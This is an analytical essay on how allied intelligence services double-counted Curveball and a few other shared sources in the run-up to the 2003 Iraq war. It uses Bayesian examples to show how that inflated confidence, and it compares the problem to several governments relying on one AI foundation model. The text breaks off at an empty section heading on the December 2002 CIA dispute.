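# Shared sources in the allied assessments of Iraqi weapons before 2003, and what they suggest about governments that consult one AI model

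## What allied governments believed about Iraqi weapons, and what makes two reports independent

In March 2003 the United States and Britain, with a few allies, invaded Iraq. For months their governments had argued that Saddam Hussein kept chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build a nuclear one, in violation of United Nations resolutions passed after the 1991 Gulf War. Other major intelligence services also thought Iraq had such weapons. After the invasion, a team of specialists searched the country for sixteen months and found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions but no sign of an active program to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

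The allied intelligence services did not reach their mistaken conclusions independently. They shared reports, and on some points several of them relied on a single informant or set of documents, so their agreement seemed to be stronger evidence than it was. Governments could make a similar mistake if several of them consulted the same AI model in a crisis and were reassured by getting the same answer.

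### The claims and the search

The American claims come from *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) issued in October 2002. An NIE is the agreed written judgment of the country's intelligence agencies. Three days after the NIE, the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified paper. The key judgments of the two were almost identical, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's chapter *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, so anyone who read both had in effect read one assessment twice. The British claims come from *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a British Government dossier that Prime Minister Tony Blair presented to the public in September 2002.

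The Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons afterwards, working from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *Finding the Truth* by Charles Duelfer, the Group's last head. Its conclusions appeared in the comprehensive report that Duelfer issued in 2004 as Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence, which has a separate part on *Biological Warfare*. A presidential commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman then compared the estimate with those conclusions in its *Case Study* of Iraq.

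| | American estimate | British dossier | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a weapon within the decade, but not before 2007 to 2009 unless it got fissile material abroad | Iraq had tried covertly to buy technology, had recalled specialists and had sought uranium from Africa | Iraq had not tried to rebuild its capability after 1991, and its enrichment work essentially ended that year |
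| Biological | Every key part of the program was active; mobile plants could match Iraq's whole output from before the Gulf War in three to six months | Iraq went on producing agents and had developed mobile laboratories | Iraq abandoned its program in late 1995; the Group found no mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production of mustard gas and nerve agents and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons | Iraq went on producing agents; its forces could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of later production |

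On missiles the agencies were right: Iraq had deployed types that flew beyond the United Nations limit of 150 kilometers.

The American agencies had high confidence in their judgments about chemical and biological weapons, although they conceded in the same estimate that they had little specific information on the chemical stockpile. Three bodies recorded dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons effort. The Department of Energy accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program but doubted that certain aluminum tubes, which most agencies thought were centrifuge parts, were meant for it. The Air Force's intelligence director thought that Iraq's drones were mainly for reconnaissance. No agency disputed in the key judgments that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The British dossier contained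 no dissents, and Blair wrote in its foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam had continued to produce such weapons.

The Iraq Inquiry, the later British investigation of the war, cites the Iraq Survey Group's finding that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his arsenal of banned weapons. The Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence judged that by 2003 Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. Saddam also told his interrogators that he had deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq had such weapons, to deter Iran, according to the summary in the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004). Every intelligence service watching Iraq from outside faced this ambiguity, which can lead observers to the same mistake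 even if they share no reports.

Defenders of the American agencies point out that other services made the same mistake. Robb and Silberman's commission accepted the point only in part. It did not blame the agencies for suspecting, given Saddam's record, that Iraq still had weapons, but it did blame them for missing weaknesses in the evidence that they could have known about at the time. The other services' agreement counts in the agencies' favor only to the extent that those services reached their view independently, and judging that requires tracing how a report passed from its source to each service.

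### From an informant to a head of government

The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by Lord Butler and four other Privy Counsellors, describes how intelligence reaches the British government. In the first stage, collection, an official called a case officer talks to the informant, interprets and often translates his words, and writes a report. The informant may be repeating what a friend told him, which makes the report third-hand before anyone else in government reads it.

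Three intelligence-collecting services matter most in the Iraq case. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), also called MI6, collects and issues reports from human sources. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, debriefed Curveball, the Iraqi engineer who invented an account of mobile germ-weapon plants. Defense HUMINT, the human-intelligence service of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, distributed his reports in Washington.

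Next, someone has to vet the source, which means checking that he is who he claims to be, had the access he claims, and is reliable. The Committee of Privy Counsellors says vetters should ask whether he understands what he is reporting, whether the other side could be controlling him or feeding him information, how badly he wants money or wants to please, and whether he is fabricating. Part of this work should fall to auditors who can look at a case without regard to how valuable its reports appear. The Committee adds that, in general, only the agency that collected a report can vet it properly.

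Vetting a source is harder when the report comes from another country. A liaison service is a foreign intelligence service that passes reports to another country's service, often without giving access to the source. Without that access, the receiving service cannot question the source and has to take much of the vetting on trust. One entry in the American estimate begins "A foreign government service reported" and describes an alleged plan by Niger to send uranium to Iraq. A reader could not tell from that entry which service it was or where that service had got the story.

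Analysts then try to make sense of the report alongside others. This requires expertise, which few people have in subjects such as biological weapons or uranium enrichment. In Britain, the Defence Intelligence Staff in the Ministry of Defence does much of this work.

The agreed assessment comes after analysis. The Assessments Staff, about thirty officials in the Cabinet Office, write a draft, which specialists usually debate. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which includes the heads of the agencies and senior policy officials, then settles the text for ministers. The JIC issues a single position without recording dissents, whereas American estimates do record them. Representatives of the American, Canadian and Australian intelligence communities attend some of its meetings, so allied views can influence one another even this late in the process.

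Intelligence finally reaches the head of government in a briefing. For the American president, this is the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles under headlines. Robb and Silberman's commission found that the articles had little room to express doubt and the headlines had none. It also found that daily reports on one topic seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source.

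By this point it is often no longer clear where a report came from, partly for good reason. Intelligence services protect their informants by saying little about them, and Blair explained in the dossier's foreword that the agencies could not be specific about their sources. A minister who wants to know whether two reports are independent usually has to ask someone who handled them at an earlier stage, and that person may work for another country.

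### When a second report adds something

A report is corroborated when a second source that does not depend on the first supports it. This can be hard to recognize. In an example from the Committee of Privy Counsellors, an informant reports that a factory has started operating, and photographs show trucks moving around it. The photographs seem to confirm his report, but he may have seen only the trucks. In that case, the report and the photographs both rest on the same activity outside the factory, and neither shows what is happening inside.

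A shared source is a single origin of evidence that several assessors rely on. It does no harm as long as everyone knows it is shared. It becomes harmful in circular reporting, when one report arrives by several routes and someone mistakes it for separate confirmation. For example, a German report might go to London and Washington, and an American summary of it might later reach London too. London would then have documents from two allies that both depend on the same informant.

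The British Government wrote in the dossier that Iraq had developed mobile laboratories, "corroborating earlier reports" of mobile production. The word "corroborating" is justified only if the newer sources had learned of the laboratories independently of the earlier ones. Readers of the dossier could not check whether they had.

A single source can still be valuable. The Committee of Privy Counsellors observes that one photograph of missiles on their launchers, deployed with a division in the field, outweighs any number of agents' reports that the division has no missiles. Several sources can also mislead together, because an enemy may have arranged them. Before the Normandy landings, for example, the Allies fed the German command false signs through many channels at once. Analysts therefore need to know where each source got its information, as well as how many there are.

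Assessors with separate evidence can still err together if they share reasoning, meaning that they interpret evidence in the same way, such as through a common assumption or a common AI model. In the Iraq case, the obvious common assumption was that Iraq was hiding weapons. After the Gulf War, the American agencies learned that Iraq's nuclear program had gone well beyond what any intelligence organization had estimated, and they did not want to be fooled again. Robb and Silberman's commission thought it reasonable for analysts to start from that hypothesis, but found that it hardened over time into a presumption. Analysts came to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some took contrary evidence as a further sign of concealment. An analyst who would count a piece of evidence as support whatever it showed should not become more or less confident after seeing it.

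The Committee of Privy Counsellors recalls an older British case of the same fault in a single adviser. During the Second World War, the main British rocket expert looked at pictures of the German V-2 on its test stand and declared that it could not be a rocket. He knew only solid-fuel rockets, and a solid-fuel rocket of that size was impracticable, but the V-2 ran on liquid fuel. Any department that consulted him would have received the same wrong answer, however good its own photographs were.

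### What double counting does to the odds

An invented example shows roughly how large the error is. An analyst wants to know whether certain weapons plants exist, and starts from even odds. A source says "the plants exist" with probability 0.8 if they do and 0.2 if they do not, so his report is four times as likely if the plants exist. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the analyst multiplies the odds by four. Even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

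If two more sources of the same quality report the same thing, and all three are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by four twice more and reaches 64 to 1, or about 98.5%. Sources are independent if, for someone who already knew whether the plants existed, learning what one source reported would not change the chance of what another reports. Good independent sources will still often agree, because they are looking at the same facts. But if all three reports are copies of one report, the second and third are certain to match the first whether or not the plants exist. Those two copies each multiply the odds by one, so the probability stays at 80%.

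Next, allow a 30% chance that the source is a fabricator who would report the plants in either case. The chance of hearing his report is then:

- if the plants exist, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86;
- if they do not, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

The report is now only about twice as likely if the plants exist as if they don't, so it supports a probability of about 66% that they exist. An analyst who hears it three times and takes it for three independent reports ends up at about 88%, and one who also doesn't know about the doubts about the source ends up at 98.5%. Better vetting would reveal those doubts, and tracing the report to its origin would prevent the triple counting. A government that does only one of the two will still be too confident.

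The same arithmetic applies to shared reasoning. Suppose three governments hold separate evidence of the original quality, but there is a 30% chance that an assumption they share leads them all to answer yes whatever the facts. Three yeses then have a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8³, or about 0.66, if the plants exist, and of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2³, or about 0.31, if they do not. They support a probability of about 68% that the plants exist, hardly more than the 66% supported by one government's yes. If each government had run its own separate 30% risk of such an error, three yeses would have supported 88%. Under the shared assumption, yeses from two governments, with no third consulted, support a slightly higher probability than yeses from three, at just under 70%. Governments judging for themselves would sometimes disagree, so the longer the run of yeses, the more likely it is that the assumption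 produced them.

A shared AI model could take the place of that assumption. Several governments might well consult the same foundation model, which is an AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and many users then adapt for many tasks. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies attempt it, so a ministry that wants the most capable system has few to choose from. Allies that already exchange intelligence also have reason to buy systems that work together. Even if each government gave the model its own secret reports and received its own answer, all the answers would depend on the same way of interpreting evidence. Wherever the model drew on its training data for facts, the answers would also share a source.

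## Curveball and German intelligence

Much of the allied case about Iraqi biological weapons came from Curveball, a source handled by Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, even though Germany refused to join the invasion. Only the BND questioned him at length before the war, so every other government that used his story relied on what the BND wrote down and what it chose to say about his reliability.

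### The asylum seeker and his story

Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, flew to Munich on a tourist visa in November 1999 and applied for asylum. He told immigration officials that he had embezzled Iraqi government money and would face prison at home, according to *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, a 2005 Los Angeles Times investigation. The newspaper interviewed about thirty intelligence officials, including five senior ones from the BND. The Germans sent him to Zirndorf, a refugee center near Nuremberg. The BND had a branch office just outside the gates, and Iraqis in the camp passed around a rumor that it offered an easy way out, according to a Der Spiegel series quoted in The American Prospect.

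Curveball then told BND officers that he had led a team that equipped trucks to produce germ agents. He said he had graduated first in his engineering class in Baghdad in 1994 and started working the next year for Rihab Taha, one of the heads of Iraq's earlier germ-weapons program. He said that in 1997 he had helped assemble a truck-mounted unit at Djerf al Nadaf, a cluster of warehouses southeast of Baghdad. He named six sites and more than a dozen co-workers. He sketched the equipment, gave its dimensions and temperature ranges, and helped the Germans build a scale model of the warehouse that showed trucks entering and leaving at either end.

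The BND officials told the newspaper that Curveball had claimed less than the Americans later attributed to him. He had visited only one of the six sites and knew of the others second-hand. He could not say which microbes the trucks were for, and he never claimed to have made a germ agent or seen one made. Accounts differ on whether he claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that supposedly killed twelve technicians. The BND supervisor on the case said that he had only heard rumors of it, but the Robb-Silberman commission's *Case Study* says he claimed to have been there. US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council in February 2003 that an eyewitness had been at the site.

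Curveball's story of germ factories on trucks fitted what outsiders already suspected. A United Nations inspector had speculated about such factories in a 1992 memo, and inspectors had searched for them without success. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made germ weapons before the Gulf War but denied ever having had mobile plants. Curveball also did not claim expertise in biological weapons, and a BND analyst told the Los Angeles Times that it would have been easier to assume he was lying if he had. This is weak evidence for his story, since an impostor who knew little about germs would also have described only the machinery.

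United Nations inspectors reached Djerf al Nadaf on February 8, 2003. They found no garage doors where Curveball had described them, and a solid six-foot wall around most of the building would have blocked the trucks. After the invasion, American investigators found his personnel file, which showed that he had come last in his class, worked as a junior trainee, and lost his job in 1995, just when the secret program was supposed to have begun. The *Case Study* adds that travel records put him outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. In 1995, officials at his old workplace had considered mounting seed-handling machinery on trucks, so he may have based the story on something real.

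He gained a good deal by talking. Germany gave him asylum, and the BND gave him a furnished apartment, language lessons and a stipend large enough that he did not need to work. He largely stopped cooperating in 2001, once asylum was granted. The CIA later supposed that he had lied to get asylum. Its investigators looked for signs that the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam, had coached him, and found none.

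Curveball denied lying until February 2011, when he told the Guardian that he had made up the trucks and the secret factories (interview reprinted in Common Dreams, 2011). He gave a nobler motive than the one the CIA had attributed to him. The Local reports that he told a German newspaper he wanted to increase the pressure on Saddam and had thought his questioners were weapons inspectors. The travel records and the personnel file fit his admission, but only his word supports the motive he gave, which does not explain why he lost interest in 2001 while Saddam was still in power.

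### How his words reached other services

The BND assigned two case officers and a team of chemists, biologists and other experts to Curveball, and debriefed him from January 2000 to September 2001. Bob Drogin, a reporter on the Los Angeles Times investigation, told Harper's in *Six Questions for Bob Drogin on Curveball and the Iraq War* (2007) that such a debriefing normally takes a few weeks, or perhaps a few months for someone important. Curveball kept changing his story and at one point tried to run away.

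Curveball usually spoke Arabic through an interpreter, sometimes English, and increasingly the German he was learning. BND officers wrote summaries in German and sent them to British intelligence and to Munich House, the local base of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The American team there translated them into English and wrote its own summaries for Defense HUMINT near Washington. Defense HUMINT passed 95 reports to the CIA's center for weapons analysis, where artists turned Curveball's rough sketches into detailed drawings. By the time an American analyst read Curveball's account, it could have been translated twice and summarized twice.

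On January 24, 2003, the CIA asked the BND for a transcript of Curveball's questioning within three days. It would have shown which details he volunteered and which ones his questioners suggested to him. The BND refused, according to *The Record on Curveball* (2007) by John Prados of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. SIS also had a grievance with the BND, whose reports to London lacked a technical detail.

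The BND also refused to let the Americans question Curveball, telling them that he hated Americans and spoke no English. It made one exception in May 2000, when it let an American doctor take a blood sample to test for exposure to germ agents. The BND introduced the doctor as a German, so the doctor kept quiet, and was surprised to hear Curveball speak excellent English to the others in the room. The claim that he hated Americans was doubtful too. After the war, his mother told American investigators that he loved Americans and showed them the posters of American rock stars in his bedroom.

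The refusal was not unusual in itself. A former CIA officer told the Los Angeles Times that his own agency would never have let the Germans see one of its sources. In the autumn of 2002 the BND agreed to let CIA analysts send questions for Curveball, but it still would not let them meet him.

Meeting Curveball before the war would probably have made a difference. The BND finally allowed a meeting in March 2004, and a CIA officer fluent in German questioned him about the contradictions in his account and showed him satellite pictures of the sites. Tyler Drumheller, then head of the CIA's European division, recalled that the officer concluded within about a week that Curveball was lying. The officer could draw on a year of searches in Iraq. But two foreign services had already pointed out in 2001 that pictures of Djerf al Nadaf showed a wall across the trucks' supposed route, so an interviewer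 could have asked about the wall well before the war.

### What the Germans themselves believed

The BND presented the laboratories to German politicians as more than a rumor. *Iraq has mobile labs to produce bio weapons*, a Zee News article of February 1, 2003, cited a report in the magazine Focus that the BND believed Iraq could produce chemical and biological weapons in laboratories hidden in ordinary-looking trucks. August Hanning, the head of the BND, had briefed the foreign affairs committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, in November 2002. He told the deputies that Iraq had bought equipment for the laboratories in Germany. The deputies had promised to keep the briefing secret. The BND did not immediately comment on the Focus article, but it confirmed that it had given United Nations inspectors information about Iraq with the government's consent.

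It is harder to establish how much of this belief rested on Curveball. If Hanning described the purchases in Germany correctly, they were a different kind of evidence, but buying laboratory equipment does not show that anyone mounted it on a truck. The BND officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times mentioned no second German source for the trucks. They said their American colleagues had told them many times that three or four sources supported the story. While watching Powell's speech, the BND supervisor assumed the Americans had much more evidence, from satellites, aircraft and special forces.

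The Americans got Curveball's story from the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, and then told the BND that other informants had confirmed it. Those informants later proved to be frauds. If the American assurances made the BND more willing to stand by Curveball, its continued support gave the Americans little new evidence for his story.

The BND also had evidence that Iraq's weapons were gone. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, had fled to Jordan in 1995. According to the Spiegel series, he told BND interviewers that none of the weapons were left. Kamil had far better access to the programs than Curveball, a trainee engineer, but he had also spent years hiding them from inspectors.

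The German government's position was more guarded than Hanning's briefing. Joschka Fischer, who was foreign minister at the time, told the press in 2011 that Berlin had thought Curveball might be right or might be a liar (Common Dreams, 2011, reprinted from the Guardian). Fischer said that Berlin had given Washington everything it had but warned that the information was unverified and could be completely wrong, and that intelligence services normally wanted at least three independent sources. He gave this account eight years after the invasion, in a memoir and at a press conference to promote it, but American messages from before the war support what he said about verification.

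### Official support and private doubt

In the autumn of 2002 Drumheller had lunch with the BND's representative in Washington and asked for access to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the representative replied that Curveball was crazy, had had a nervous breakdown, and might be a fabricator. He also warned that the BND would deny all this if pressed officially, to avoid embarrassment. The representative later disputed the word "fabricator". According to the memoir of George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, which Prados cites, the representative said he had only warned that Curveball was a single source whose information the BND could not verify.

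On December 18 the CIA formally asked again to question Curveball and said it wanted to use his reports in public. Two days later the BND refused access but agreed to public use if the Americans protected the source. Hanning sent Tenet a letter at about the same time. Max Stadler, vice-chairman of the Bundestag committee that oversees the BND, told DW in *Curveball Affair* (2008) that the BND had said in a letter that no second source had confirmed the information. Tenet wrote that he never saw Hanning's letter and had simply heard that the Germans had cleared the material.

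In January 2003, CIA officers reported that the BND could not vouch for the information and worried that Curveball might not have had direct access to what he described. They wrote in the same message that the BND would still allow the information to be used publicly and would not contradict it, as long as nobody attributed it to Germany. An aide to Tenet's deputy later told the Robb-Silberman commission that the BND officially assessed Curveball as reliable but called him a "handling problem", meaning that he drank, was unstable and was difficult to manage.

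As far as the surviving messages show, the BND warned several times in writing that Curveball's claims were unverified. The evidence that it also called him a probable fabricator is mainly Drumheller's memory of a lunch, although a colleague of his wrote in December 2002 that the Germans had developed some doubts. The difference mattered a great deal because anyone who believed there were several other witnesses could assume that they had supplied the missing confirmation. A warning that Curveball was probably lying would still have been relevant, because it gave reason to ask why the others agreed with him.

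### The meeting of services in 2001

In December 2002 the same aide wrote a memorandum on Curveball's reliability. He noted that a foreign service had hosted a meeting in 2001 at which all the participating services judged the core of the reporting "reliable". One of the other services had recently affirmed that view but would not give details of any corroborating sources. The aide added that the host might now be lowering its own opinion of Curveball. This suggests that the host was the BND, though the *Case Study* does not name it.

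Apart from the doctor's silent visit, only the Germans had met him, though to someone counting services this looked like broad confirmation. The others could check whether his story was consistent, technically possible, and in line with their own pictures and sources. The first two checks would not catch an engineer who could design a plausible machine. If, for illustration, experts approve an honest engineer's description 95% of the time and an invented one 80% of the time, their approval multiplies the odds that the story is true by only about 1.2. The independent witness in the earlier example multiplied them by four. A second group of experts reading the same description would add even less, because the two groups would reason in the same way.

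The third check could have added more, since one of the services may have had an undisclosed source of its own. But the known evidence independent of Curveball's account was the satellite picture of the wall, which counted against him. Judging by what the aide recorded, the meeting mostly produced several endorsements of the same source. In April 2002 another service that received the reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of them, even though Curveball sometimes behaved like a fabricator. It too continued to support the reporting officially.

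### Who warned whom, and Germany's opposition to the war

The BND officials said in 2005 that they had always told Washington the story was unproven and had been shocked to hear Powell present it as fact. Powell replied that Tenet and his deputies had personally assured him that the intelligence was solid. Tenet said in 2011 that he had learned of the Germans' doubts about Curveball in 2005, "too damn late". When asked, Fischer said he did not think this was plausible. Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, complained in his own statement that when CIA officers arranged to show Curveball photographs of captured trailers after the invasion, nobody had objected that he might be a fabricator, including the foreign intelligence service that had to help.

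The Local reports that Hanning told a German newspaper that the Americans had promised him not to use the information in Powell's speech, and that he complained afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the December consent to "public use", unless he understood that phrase to exclude the speech. Curveball gave another account in a press report that Watching America translated as *I Lied to Free My Country* (2011), saying that the BND had assured him that his information would stay in Germany. After Powell's speech, the BND kept him in a hotel for about three months and did not let him watch television.

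Germany's opposition to the war did not depend on rejecting Curveball's claims. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had campaigned against any war on Iraq in the September 2002 election, two months before Hanning briefed the deputies. Fischer wrote that Berlin did not want to withhold relevant information from the Americans or take part in propaganda for a war. The writer Hans Kundnani argued in a 2011 post that Germany would have opposed the war whether or not Iraq had the weapons. He also thought the BND had inadvertently strengthened the American case by refusing access to Curveball, although the United States would probably have invaded without Curveball's claims. It would have been a mistake to infer from Germany's refusal to fight that its intelligence service doubted the mobile laboratories, at least in what it was telling the Bundestag.

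## Curveball and three other sources in American assessments

Defense HUMINT distributed 95 of Curveball's reports in Washington between January 2000 and September 2001, about one a week, and the CIA sent out six more through its own channels. Nobody in Washington who handled the reports established before the war whether he had ever worked on germ weapons. The American agencies still had high confidence by October 2002 that Iraq possessed biological weapons. In February 2003 Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that other sources had corroborated an eyewitness account of the mobile plants.

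### Who was supposed to check the source

Defense HUMINT did not try to vet Curveball. One of its officials told the Robb-Silberman commission that the service saw itself as a "conduit" for his reports and left analysts to validate him. On this view, he counted as validated if the analysts found his information credible. Defense HUMINT also argued that it could not have vetted him because the BND would not let it meet him.

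In its *Case Study*, the commission rejected both arguments. Analysts can judge whether a story is plausible, but they cannot tell from their desks whether the source held the job he claims. Operations officers are responsible for finding that out, and the CIA's officers routinely look into foreign services' sources they have never met.

The analysts who studied Curveball's claims most closely worked in WINPAC, the CIA's center for weapons analysis. In early 2000 they compared his first reports with earlier intelligence, including satellite pictures, and found them plausible. He said the mobile program began in 1995, the year Iraq admitted to its earlier germ weapons, and the analysts thought it logical that Iraq would move production onto trucks as inspectors closed in on its fixed plants. They had a motive for Iraq but no proof that Curveball had seen anything, because they were comparing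 his story with what they already thought Iraq would do.

The CIA and Defense HUMINT argued openly about vetting only after Powell's speech. On February 11, 2003, CIA operations officers wrote to Defense HUMINT, worried that nobody had vetted Curveball. A Defense HUMINT division chief forwarded the message to a subordinate and said he was "shocked" at the suggestion that the source might be unreliable. The subordinate's reply, which also reached the CIA by mistake, complained that the CIA was "up to their old tricks".

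### From "could have" to "has"

Before Curveball, the American agencies wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons. In 1999 they thought it was reviving its program and was probably still working on germ agents. Their wording then became steadily firmer:

- In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced germ agents, and added that they could not confirm it.
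- In October 2001 WINPAC judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents.
- In September 2002 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told Senate committees "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units.
- In October 2002 the agencies wrote in the National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

Other evidence contributed to the change, such as Iraq's failure to account for old stockpiles and its work on factories that could make either vaccines or weapons. But the *Case Study* treats the mobile plants as instrumental, and the agencies relied mainly on Curveball for evidence of those. A State Department analyst later said that without him, analysts could honestly have claimed only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile program and was trying to buy parts for it. A CIA analyst thought in retrospect that the flat statement in the estimate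 should have begun with "we assess".

The last three steps came after Defense HUMINT's stream of reports had ended, so the agencies grew more certain without learning much more from Curveball.

Repetition probably helped make Curveball's claims convincing. Senior officials first received his information in the spring of 2000 and kept receiving papers that relied on it until the war. The commission wrote of a "daily drumbeat" in the President's Daily Brief, and Curveball's material suited this kind of briefing. His reports were detailed and numbered about a hundred, so an analyst could include a new site or piece of equipment each time, and the articles did not look repetitive. But a fabricator can supply new details as easily as an honest witness can, so the twentieth article should hardly have changed the view of an official who had already allowed for the chance that Curveball was lying.

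In September 2001 the CIA told the Secretary of Defense that "years of fruitless searches" by United Nations inspectors indicated that the plants were well hidden. The analysts seem never to have considered that the plants might not exist.

### What the other three sources added

American intelligence agencies told readers in December 2000 that they were relying on a single source. In their October 2002 estimate, they attributed their claim about the mobile plants to multiple sources. By then three other people had reported on mobile facilities, but each had supplied only one report, while Curveball had supplied about a hundred.

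| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | How Powell described him | What emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | A chemical engineer present during production | The CIA concluded in 2004 that he had invented his account |
| A second asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | A civil engineer "in a position to know" | He withdrew his claims in October 2003 |
| A defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress | One, in March 2002 | An Iraqi major who had defected | Defense HUMINT had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
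| A fourth source | One | A source "in a position to know" | Someone else was the direct source of his report |

The civil engineer had described transportable germ-weapon equipment at an armaments factory near Baghdad, where he said Iraqis were filling warheads. When analysts could not find the equipment in satellite pictures, they concluded that Iraq was hiding it. In October 2003 the engineer told Defense HUMINT that the factory had no such equipment and that he knew of no germ-weapon production elsewhere. CIA analysts asked Defense HUMINT to find out why he had changed his story, but according to the *Case Study* the analysts got no further information, and Defense HUMINT never recalled his report.

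The major's claim was narrower than Curveball's. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories to evade inspectors, but he did not know exactly what research they would do. Even if he had been honest, a decision to build research laboratories would not have confirmed that Iraq was making germ agents on trucks.

WINPAC relied on the fourth source when it had to defend Curveball. He had reported that Iraq mounted fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, and Tenet had said that this corroborated Curveball. The CIA later discovered that the information had not come directly from the fourth source. The commission kept the details classified, but the indirect sourcing was a serious weakness. As long as analysts were wrong about where the report came from, they could not know whether anyone had seen the units, or whether the story originated with a source they had already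 counted.

The earlier invented example, in which a report from a possible fabricator roughly doubled the odds that the plants existed, gives a sense of how much the number of sources mattered. Four independent sources of that kind would raise even odds to nearly 15 to 1, or about 94%, while Curveball alone would raise them to about 66%. Removing the major would lower the four-source figure only to about 88%. That small drop is consistent with the CIA's own conclusion that sources linked to the Iraqi National Congress had a negligible effect on the overall assessments. Correcting the best-documented error, the use of the major's reporting, would have helped less than finding out how little the civil engineer and the fourth source knew.

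### A fabricator's report returns to use

Representatives of the Iraqi National Congress in Washington brought the major to the Defense Intelligence Agency in February 2002. Defense HUMINT questioned him and distributed his report. A foreign intelligence service and the CIA's operations officers soon judged him a fabricator, and Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice on their advice in May. Officials also warned senior policymakers that he was unreliable. In July, however, the CIA told senior policymakers that Iraq had mobile plants "according to defectors", and the major was one of the three defectors it cited. His claim appeared again in the October estimate and in Powell's speech.

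Defense HUMINT had never issued a recall notice, which would have told everyone who received the major's report that it was withdrawn. The fabrication notice was a separate message about the major himself, and nobody attached it to his report, which stayed in analysts' databases with no sign of a problem. An analyst who found the report would have had to remember the notice and recognize the report as the major's, which was not always obvious from the text.

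The claim also reached the estimate through the press. An annotated copy of the estimate, which lists its evidence, cites a May 2002 Vanity Fair article by David Rose that quoted the major as an unnamed defector. The estimate thus indirectly cited a man whom the government had declared a fabricator. A recall would not have withdrawn the article, though the commission thought a recall would probably have stopped Powell from repeating the error.

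A Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the fabrication notice had another chance to stop the report. He attended the meetings on February 2 and 3, 2003, where officials reviewed Powell's draft, but said he had not realized that the passage came from the major. He had also cleared the major's report for declassification without noticing whose it was.

Defense HUMINT later began reissuing such reports with the warning attached. But the *Case Study* points out that the agencies had no electronic record of which sources each finished paper or briefing had used. Even after withdrawing a report, they could not easily find every conclusion that depended on it.

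### Early warnings about Curveball

The first warning came from an American doctor, a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, who met Curveball in May 2000. His tests could not establish whether Curveball had been exposed to a germ agent, but he noticed that Curveball seemed to have a terrible hangover. The doctor told CIA officials informally about this and about Curveball's good English, and WINPAC's analysts knew that the doctor suspected alcoholism. They do not seem to have thought a drinking problem was relevant to Curveball's descriptions of machinery. His English should have troubled them more, because it meant that the service vouching for him had given Washington a false reason for denying access to him.

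In early 2001 the CIA heard that Curveball was "out of control" and that the BND could not find him. Operations officers shared these messages with WINPAC's analysts, but the CIA did not pass them to analysts in other agencies. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department accepted the estimate's section on biological weapons without information that might have made them object.

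The wall across the trucks' route at Djerf al Nadaf contradicted Curveball's story more directly. It appeared in satellite pictures as early as May 1997. Curveball did not seem to know about it, and the simplest explanation was that he had not been at the site since the wall went up. WINPAC's analysts set the problem aside because the rest of his account still seemed plausible. Information from 1998 indicated that the Iraqis had broken part of the wall and rebuilt it, so most analysts decided that it was temporary. Some speculated that Iraq had built it to deceive American satellites.

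Another foreign service reported its own doubts about Curveball in April 2002, but WINPAC's analysts still found him credible. They pointed to the detail in his reports, the technical soundness of the design and the fourth source.

At the lunch in the autumn of 2002, the BND's representative reportedly called Curveball a possible fabricator. This warning failed to change the judgment for a different reason. Drumheller said he had passed it to WINPAC, to the office of James Pavitt, head of the CIA's operations directorate, and to his own subordinate responsible for Germany, whom Prados names as Margaret Henoch. At the time he thought it was "no big deal". Like the BND supervisor, he assumed that other sources supported the case, and he could not imagine Curveball was "it".

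The estimate went to press in early October, at about the time of the lunch. It described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". The word apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible, but an official who didn't know this would have taken it as a judgment of the man. The estimate did not mention that no American had questioned him or that he had been difficult to handle.

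John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, later argued that a warning as serious as the one Drumheller described should have gone out at once as a formal notice, with some or all of the reports withdrawn. This is a fair criticism of Drumheller, because a written notice would have been much harder to miss than a remark passed between offices.

### The dispute inside the CIA in December 2002

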